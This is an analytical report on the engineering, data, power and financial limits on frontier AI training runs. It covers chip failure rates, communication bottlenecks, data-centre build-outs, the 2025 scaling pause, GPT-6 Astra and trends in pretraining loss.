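The CERN Council endorsed FCC-ee as the preferred next flagship on 22 May 2026, but will not decide whether to build it until about 2028. Womersley's *Cern can’t brush off German objections to flagship project* (2024) reports that Germany, which provides 21 percent of CERN's budget, called the project "not affordable" in 2024. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reports that the current director-general was still trying to win over governments in October 2026, while defence spending and ageing populations competed for public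 money. The following month, Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI’s Cern funding withdrawal* (2026) described protests at Britain's decision to stop supporting an upgrade to one of the LHC's experiments.

Local opposition could also matter. Terra (2026) reported in *Haute Savoie : 80 élus exigent plus de transparence sur le méga-collisionneur* that eighty French and Swiss elected officials had demanded more transparency and raised environmental concerns. CERN has until 1 March 2027 to respond to the public consultations in both countries.

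China has designed a similar collider but left it out of its 2026–30 plan. Its physicists hope to join the FCC, but will try again for their own machine if CERN has not approved FCC-ee by 2029.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The budget arithmetic applies to AI whenever training compute grows faster than computation gets cheaper, because the largest run then gets more expensive. AI developers, like particle physicists, also commit a lot of money to one project without knowing what it will produce. But a training run takes months, and developers can test their methods on smaller runs first. The SSC would have taken about a decade to build, and physicists could have learned nothing about the Higgs boson from an unfinished ring.

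Colliders earn no revenue, so even a great discovery does not pay for the next machine. AI companies can sell access to their models, and a successful training run may raise the limit on spending for the next one. That limit still depends on customers and investors, who can lose patience as Congress did.

A large training run is also easier to abandon than a half-built collider. A developer can use the same chips to train smaller models or answer users' requests, whereas the SSC's tunnels were nearly worthless. An investor bought the site in 2006 to build a data storage centre but died before work began. Because AI hardware has other uses, developers risk less by preparing for a record run and lose less if they decide against it.

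Rivalry may push both colliders and AI training runs to be larger than their immediate goals require. According to Riordan, the SSC's planners rejected 20 TeV largely because CERN could eventually have come close to it in its existing tunnel. An AI company might likewise choose a larger training run to stay ahead of a competitor. For colliders, the same rivalry made foreign governments less willing to share the cost.

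## Physical and engineering limits on frontier AI training runs

Steam generating units stopped growing when breakdowns in the largest ones cancelled the savings from building bigger. Breakdowns are also a problem for large AI training runs, which depend on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working together for months. Developers also have to move data between the chips, power them and find enough training data. If training runs keep growing at recent rates, some of these constraints could start to limit them within a few years, but most of them raise costs or cause delays rather than setting a maximum size.

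### Breakdowns in large clusters

Usually, a training run can continue only if every chip works. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state. When a chip fails, they replace it, restart the whole cluster and resume from the last checkpoint.

The best-known public record of training interruptions comes from Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the run used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every 3.1 hours. That is one interruption per chip every 5.8 years. If the rate per chip stays the same, doubling the number of chips halves the time between interruptions.

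| Chips | Time between interruptions at Llama 3's rate |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes |
| 440,000 | 7 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes |

Real clusters depart from this rule in both directions. *TrainMover* (2024) gives 7.9 hours between interruptions for a 1,024-chip job at Meta and 2.7 hours for Llama 3, apparently because it also counts planned interruptions. Strict proportionality would have put Llama 3 at half an hour, so its chips must have been much more reliable than those in the smaller job. But *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips, which is worse than the table suggests. The same paper reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a Meta job on about 32,000 chips. With eight chips per server, that rate would imply one interruption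 every 50 minutes at 100,000 chips.

Restarts also take longer in a large cluster. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. At 100,000 chips, a full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44 percent of the time.

These figures imply a maximum useful size. Let N be the number of chips, R the restart time and F the running time per chip between failures, here 18 minutes × 100,000, or 1.8 million chip-minutes. Failures come every F/N minutes, so the cluster does as much work as

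N × (1 − R × N/F)

chips that never fail. This is largest when N = F/(2R).

| Chips in the cluster | Equivalent working chips, 10-minute restarts | Equivalent working chips, 3-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 36,100 | 45,800 |
| 90,000 | 45,000 | 76,500 |
| 150,000 | 25,000 | 112,500 |
| 300,000 | none | 150,000 |

With 10-minute restarts, a cluster does the most work at 90,000 chips, and one of 150,000 does less than one of 50,000. Better reliability raises the best size, as it does in the model of steam units. Cutting restarts to 3 minutes raises it to 300,000 chips. These figures assume that failures are evenly spaced. If failures come at random, and a failure during a restart forces another restart, the best size with 10-minute restarts is 180,000 chips.

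### Recovering without a full restart

Meta's engineers avoided full restarts by dividing 98,000 chips into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that each failure then stops the whole cluster for about 3 minutes and leaves it at eleven-twelfths of full capacity for another 7, which raises useful time from 44 to 80 percent. The calculation appears to count two software fixes that the team had not yet tested at full scale. With the delays the team measured, useful time would be about 72 percent. The team had to test the effect on model quality with only 256 chips, and found no lasting harm.

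In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) at Google loosened the connection between groups of chips further. Each group trains separately and sends its changes to the model in the background to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived. They simulated failures on up to 2.4 million chips, assuming that each chip fails once a year, about six times as often as the chips that trained Llama 3 did.

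| Simulated chips | Whole cluster stops | Cluster continues without the failed part | 16 independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% useful | 88% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 86% |

The models trained this way did about as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained ones. But they had at most 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the model in Meta's 98,000-chip test had several trillion.

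Another approach is to give several groups overlapping data, so that a failed group's work is not lost. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for systems of up to 600,000 chips and found that it cut training time by 40–50 percent compared with ordinary duplication. It still needed two to three times the computation of a run without duplication.

As checkpoints get faster to save and load, finding the faulty part becomes the main delay, according to *SCOUT* (2026). The hardest faults to find are those that corrupt results without stopping a chip. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and some investigations took days.

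Breakdowns are therefore a growing problem, though engineers have so far found ways to contain it. More powerful chips help because a run needs fewer of them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a data center in Memphis that by June 2026 had the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s from roughly 440,000 newer chips. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, a run on the whole site would be interrupted every 7 minutes, compared with every 3 minutes if it used 1.1 million H100s. This benefit depends on new chips being as reliable as old ones, and makers of steam units learned not to assume that about their own new equipment.

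### Communication between chips

At each training step, the cluster processes a batch of tokens (words or parts of words), calculates how to change each parameter to improve the model's predictions, and applies the average change. The next step starts from the updated model, so chips splitting a batch must combine their results before going on. A large model also doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split its layers across many chips, which must pass intermediate results to each other several times within a step.

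A bigger batch gives more chips something to do at once and reduces the number of steps. The benefit fades once the batch is large enough to show clearly which way the parameters should move. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use an approximation from earlier research for the improvement per step:

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + b_c/b)

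Here b is the batch size and b_c is the critical batch size. A training step achieves half the maximum improvement at the critical size and 80 percent at four times that size, so quadrupling the cluster's work per step from the critical size increases progress per step by a factor of only 1.6.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used this idea to estimate the largest possible three-month run. They assumed a model with 100 layers, each needing four operations in sequence per step, and a minimum delay of 9 microseconds per operation. A step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which allows about 2.2 billion steps in three months. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can process 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 tokens per parameter, so the model would have 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the largest run is therefore

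6 × 4.4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.8 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP

Under these assumptions, a larger run could not finish in three months, however many chips were added. This is the closest of the engineering limits to a hard ceiling, but it is very distant. At September 2024 rental prices, even a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

Communication starts to waste computing capacity much earlier. In runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, H100s would wait for data so much that their utilization would fall below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain. The largest data center in late 2026 has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. A three-month run using all of it at 40 percent of its theoretical speed would reach roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a quarter of that threshold.

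Both limits are very sensitive to the assumptions. They rise with the square of the batch size and of the run's length, and fall with the square of the number of layers. A nine-month run would raise the threshold ninefold, to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the critical batch size grows as quickly as researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported, the threshold becomes 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their formulas could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. They also left out chip failures, which makes the estimates somewhat optimistic.

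Faster chips alone do not relax this limit. An H100 server does arithmetic about three times as fast as the previous generation but has only twice the network speed, and its estimated threshold is slightly lower. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that better connections would raise the threshold, to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP if all the chips were linked as fast as those inside one server, and to 5 × 10³¹ if delays were also cut tenfold. Nvidia has since moved partway in this direction, with racks that link 72 chips at high speed instead of 8. If it works for very large models, Google's method of merging changes in the background would also remove much of the waiting that the 2024 analysis assumed.

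### How long a run should last

Developers have enlarged training runs partly by making them longer. Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop lengthening at around nine months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms.

The limit follows from a simple calculation. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and runs the training for T years up to that date. A longer run has more time but has to start with older technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the result is proportional to

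T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold per dollar. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the past trend, runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

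Nothing prevents a longer run, and by this formula a 12-month run achieves only 6 percent less than one of the best length. Faster hardware improvement shortens the best run, because developers gain more by waiting for better chips before they start. At the more recent rate of 1.49-fold a year that Epoch AI reports, the best length falls to 8.0 months.

If runs stop getting longer, the main effect would be slower growth in training compute. Growth of fivefold a year would fall to about 3.6-fold (5/1.4) unless developers add chips faster than before.

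### Power and construction time

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is the largest AI data center in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that its computing hardware can draw 1,246 MW and matches the capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Earlier in November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the site at 946 MW, behind Amazon's 1,037 MW site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. About a fifth of these power estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Cooling adds 20 to 40 percent to the power draw, so Colossus 2 may need about as much electricity as one of the world's largest nuclear reactors produces.

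Construction of Colossus 2 has been quick. Workers began clearing land in February 2025, and the site had 239 MW of computing hardware by October 2025 and 946 MW by June 2026. The company saved time by installing its own gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI finds that a data center more typically takes about 2.1 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. Several larger sites are under way.

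| Site | Planned power for computing | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate, New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

More efficient chips directly ease the power limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months (2.3-fold growth a year), while the record for computing capacity has doubled every 7 months (3.3-fold). At these rates, the amount of computing each megawatt supports grows about 1.4-fold a year.

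Even so, the largest site's capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, while training compute is growing about fivefold. Runs are also getting 1.4 times longer each year, which brings the combined growth to about 4.6-fold. Once runs stop getting longer, a developer that kept each run at one site would fall behind the trend in training compute. Known projects suggest that the largest site's growth will slow. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which is 2.5 times Colossus 2's current capacity. At the recent growth rate, the largest site would reach about 3.6 times that capacity by then. Companies could still announce or speed up other projects before that date.

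Power shortages thus mostly delay training runs. A developer that cannot get enough electricity at one site can wait for a new power supply, buy more efficient chips or use several sites at once.

### Training across several sites

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single cluster had enough computing capacity. Training runs could spread much further, since the 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks together have more than twelve times the power capacity of Colossus 2. But these data centers belong to many different companies, which also need them to serve customers.

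Chips take longer to exchange data when they are farther apart. In Meta's 98,000-chip cluster, which occupied four neighbouring buildings, a message between buildings took 30 times as long as one within a rack. The engineers therefore kept each copy of the model inside one building, so only the combined changes to the model at the end of each step had to travel between buildings. With this arrangement, even long distances add little delay, because light crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 5 milliseconds, while a step in Meta's run took about 20 seconds.

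The amount of data is a bigger problem. Suppose two sites train a trillion-parameter model and exchange a two-byte number for each parameter at every 20-second step. Each site has to send 2 terabytes per step, or 0.8 terabits per second. Long-distance fibre can carry that much, but the developer has to build or rent the link and keep it working for months. Douillard and colleagues report that their method needs about a hundred times less bandwidth, which would reduce the rate in this example to 8 gigabits per second.

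The method also works with chips of different ages. One test combined two generations of Google chips, with the slowest groups running 18 percent behind the fastest, and trained a small model about as well as when every group waited for the others. A developer could therefore add a new data center to a run without retiring the old ones. If this also works for frontier models, the size of the largest site will no longer determine the size of the largest run.

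### The supply of training data

Larger runs also need more data. If a model has one parameter for every 20 tokens, D tokens of training data correspond to

6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOP

Data therefore has to grow as the square root of compute, or about 2.2-fold a year when compute grows fivefold.

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032. By the formula above, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the full range is roughly 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁹. Text could therefore run short at about the same run size at which communication becomes a problem. Developers who train smaller models on more than 20 tokens per parameter, to make them cheaper to use,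 may run short at a smaller run size. After training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's researchers said that data had already become a tighter constraint than compute in some areas.

Developers can train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a dataset were almost as useful as the same amount of new text, but that the benefit of further passes faded and eventually disappeared. Because compute grows with the square of the data, four passes would support a run using 16 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, runs would reach that size in less than two years.

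Models can also produce their own training data, although this works much better when something outside the model can check it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that smaller versions of Llama 3 improved when trained on the output of a larger one, but training the largest version on its own output did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta's researchers then had the model write programs, ran them, and let the model correct any that failed. About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The researchers kept only examples that passed every check, which left about a million useful for training.

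Answers in mathematics and programming can often be checked automatically. Essays and historical judgments are harder to check this way, so human writing remains more important for training in those areas. The stock of existing human text sets a nearly hard limit, since better chips cannot add to it. But where automatic checks exist, the limit is mainly the cost of generating and testing examples, which falls as chips become more efficient.

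## Demand and money for larger AI training runs

Developers can get past most of the engineering limits if someone pays for the work. Whether someone pays depends on customers' demand for AI services, such as a chatbot's answers or a coding agent's work, and on developers' demand for larger training runs. Developers want a record-sized run only if they expect it to improve their models more than other uses of the same chips and money. Demand for services can grow quickly while demand for larger runs stalls, as happened for a time in 2025.

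### Why more customers need not mean larger runs

A developer pays for a training run once and can then sell the resulting model to any number of customers. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what this implies for the size of the run. Suppose that each doubling of training compute improves the model by the same amount, and that each of N customers pays k per unit of improvement. A run of T FLOP is then worth N·k·ln(T) to the developer. If a FLOP costs p, the run costs p·T. The best size is where one more FLOP adds as much revenue as cost, or Nk/T = p, which gives

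T* = Nk/p

The developer therefore spends p·T* = N·k on the run, whatever a FLOP costs.

| Change | Best spending on the run | Best training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chips become twice as cost-efficient | Unchanged | Doubles |
| Algorithms make every FLOP twice as useful | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Three times as many customers | Triples | Triples |
| Three times as many customers, each paying a third as much for improvement | Unchanged | Unchanged |

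The first row is the case where price elasticity is exactly 1. In the second, better algorithms raise the value of the run from N·k·ln(T) to N·k·ln(2T). This adds the same amount at every size, so the best size stays the same. Fuel savings likewise did not change the best size of a steam unit. In the last row, the market for AI services grows without the largest run getting bigger.

Scarce chips act like a higher p, because a chip being used for training cannot serve customers. The model leaves out the cost of running the finished AI model, which is higher for larger AI models and rises with every customer. It also leaves out competition, which can push a developer to train a larger AI model than demand from its own customers would justify.

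### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Part of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute comes from cheaper computation. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold each year since 2023. Because growth factors multiply, cheaper computation's share of the total is ln(1.49)/ln(5), or about 25 percent. The length of training runs has also grown about 1.4-fold each year.

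| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More performance per dollar | 1.49 | 25% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| More money spent on chips for each month of training | 2.4 | 54% |
| Training compute | 5 | 100% |

The last two sources both make a run more expensive, and together they imply that the cost of the largest run has grown about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 3.5-fold. Three-quarters of the growth in computation has therefore come from developers spending more, and only a quarter from the efficiency gains that a simple reading of Jevons would emphasise. Cheaper computation may also have encouraged some of the spending, but this calculation cannot separate that effect.

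The 25 percent figure is probably a little high. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the longer-run improvement rate of about 30 percent a year, which Epoch AI has also used, the share falls to 16 percent.

If developers stopped increasing their spending on the largest run, better chips would still make its training compute grow 1.49-fold a year, doubling every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months. Spending would have to fall by about a third every year for the largest run to stop growing while chips improved at this rate.

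Better algorithms are a separate source of efficiency, because they produce a better model from the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by combining the public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and newer model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The largest runs used a hundred million times less compute than a 10²⁷ FLOP run, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

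### The pause of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, in February 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed in August and outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although its final training run very likely used less compute, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor.

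Epoch AI thinks the main reason was a cheaper way to improve models. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then developed the methods behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that developers could use the new methods to match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training. The tenfold saving is approximate and depends on the benchmark.

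This explains how OpenAI could match GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get an even better one. According to Epoch AI, post-training at that scale would have needed more experiments, chips and high-quality training tasks than OpenAI had at the time. Each experiment also takes longer on a large model.

Chips were scarce too. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier for Colossus 2, 200,000 H100s would need about four and a half months to finish the run. Serving users took 44 percent of OpenAI's compute, according to one estimate that Transformer cites. That would have left about 280,000 chips for everything else, so the run would have used more than two-thirds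 of the company's research capacity for months.

OpenAI was also in a hurry. Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding, and the public had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI could have waited another year for more chips and trained a larger model, but it would have lost customers.

It is less clear whether lower running costs were a motive. Smaller models cost less to run, but Epoch AI points out that OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to teach a smaller one. Training compute is also harder to define when a large model writes the training data for a small one, because the small model's final run leaves out much of the computation used to produce it.

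OpenAI's total research compute still grew. Epoch AI's $5 billion estimate for 2024 depends partly on an assumption about how OpenAI spreads the cost of its chips over time. Another plausible assumption gives $7 billion, still below the projection for 2025. OpenAI had therefore moved resources from the final training run to experiments.

The pause was also narrower than headlines about the end of scaling implied, because the industry's largest training run kept growing for a while after the leading models had stopped getting larger. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant a 56-fold increase. But a few developers did train much larger models. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost around $500 million to train, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth also used more than three times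 GPT-4's compute. Neither model was clearly better than rivals trained with less compute.

Epoch AI expected the pause to be short because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small share of the total. One estimate was that it increased tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 percent of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining after eight months, and further growth at that rate would require much more total compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

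### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company said it had built the model with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) specifies that OpenAI used these GPUs for pretraining. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the newsletter Stratechery it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

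PC Gamer's article also attributes a figure of more than 100,000 server racks to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He must have meant chips, because each of those racks holds 72 of them, and 100,000 racks would have about as much computing capacity as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Huang also mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next.

The number of chips gives a rough idea of the run's size. Each of the newer chips at Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 100,000 similar chips would equal about 250,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, they would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months and 1.1 × 10²⁷ in four. You's 2025 forecast did not include a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, so OpenAI was close to that size slightly earlier than he expected.

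The same estimate suggests that OpenAI's runs have grown more slowly than the industry trend. Leaked data cited by Transformer indicate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as powerful, so GPT-4 used the equivalent of some 8,300 H100s, and Astra used about 30 times as many. The two models were released three and a half years apart, so OpenAI's runs grew about 2.6-fold a year if both lasted equally long, or 3.2-fold if Astra's lasted twice as long. Epoch AI has limited data on closed models trained after early 2025, so the recent part of its fivefold trend is less certain than the rest. At 2.6-fold, cheaper computation would account for about 40 percent of the growth, compared with a quarter at fivefold.

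The larger run produced uneven gains. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and alignment, and compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
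| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a general index) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

A customer who needs scientific work would see a large improvement, but many programmers might hardly notice one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on the general index, higher than either OpenAI model. Comparing the two OpenAI models cannot isolate the effect of compute, because OpenAI also changed its training methods between them.

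### Whether pretraining returns are shrinking

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, provides the best public evidence so far on what pretraining still adds. It reports how well the company's models predict unseen data after pretraining alone. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to use the measure as a common basis for safety standards, but it is also relevant to whether larger runs are worth paying for.

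The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigned to the fourth. Repeating this for n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ gives

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

A lower loss is better, and e^(−loss) is the model's typical probability for the correct token. The next table converts the losses reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) into these probabilities.

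| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Researchers usually find that each tenfold increase in compute closes a fixed share of the remaining gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss. If compute grows at a steady rate, the yearly improvement in loss should therefore shrink, but OpenAI's has grown. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

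This is strong evidence against the view, common in 2025, that pretraining had stopped working. It is much weaker evidence about the return on each additional FLOP, because OpenAI plotted its models by date. A steep fall over a few months could mean that compute had become more productive or that OpenAI had used a lot more of it. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

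gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a catch-up. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once, with plenty of new chips. Brockman had described a model of about March 2026 in similar terms. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for the larger GPT-4.5.

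The catch-up explanation fits the averages fairly well. From GPT-4's release to late 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, or about 0.04 a year. That is twice the earlier rate but only about a quarter of the recent one, so much of the apparent acceleration could come from progress that OpenAI had postponed. If so, the recent rate should not last. More data from 2027 would help settle the question.

The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI tested the models on a small set of its own code, and it changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The blog describes this as doubtful but possible. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, so the improvement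 is not unique to OpenAI.

Customers also pay for more than lower loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier (range 35 to 75 percent). Developers could apparently get around half of recent progress without improving pretraining, though Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models.

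Progress on general measures of capability sped up earlier than progress on loss. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI found no such acceleration on one set of tests, which allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks.

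In 2026 the situation reversed, and loss fell faster while the general indices stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they benefit from producing many tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a reasoning model can write thousands before it answers. Until someone tests this hypothesis, a developer cannot assume that a fall in loss will bring a matching increase in what customers will pay.

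### What the largest run costs its developer

OpenAI can easily afford runs of Astra's size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, and cites reports that it spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If it averaged roughly a million H100-equivalents over the year, each cost about $15,000 a year. At this price, 250,000 of them would cost a little under $1 billion for three months, about twice Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4.

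Brockman has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. The final pretraining run of its record model would account for only about 2 percent of that. The computing shortage that contributed to the pause had also eased. The run needed about 15 percent of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, whereas a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at the start of that year would have taken at least 40 percent of the capacity it had then.

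Rapid growth would soon make the run a serious expense. If its cost rises 3.5-fold a year from $1 billion, it reaches $50 billion after

ln(50)/ln(3.5) ≈ 3.1 years

or in late 2029. As with colliders, a budget that keeps growing postpones the limit, and OpenAI's computing budget roughly tripled in 2026. If the budget continued to triple, the run's share would rise only from 2 to about 3 percent by then. Whether the largest run can keep growing thus depends mostly on whether the whole business does.

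### Money for the wider build-out

Revenue was growing fast enough in early 2026 to support much larger budgets. Anthropic's annualized revenue, its current sales rate projected over a year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centers and part of another, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025.

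The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the leading developers' demand for them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy them. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, which, combined with a 1.49-fold yearly gain in efficiency, gives almost exactly 2.5-fold growth. Efficiency therefore explains over 40 percent of the growth in new capacity, a larger share than for the biggest training runs.

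Developers can outgrow this supply for a while by taking chips from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. OpenAI's capacity had been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent and their share grows by a third each year, it will reach 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

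After that, their growth would depend on total production. To keep quadrupling capacity each year with chips that improve 1.49-fold, the industry would have to multiply its capital spending by about 2.7 every year. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI considers plausible for 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. The 2029 figure is more than 6 percent of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI itself starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

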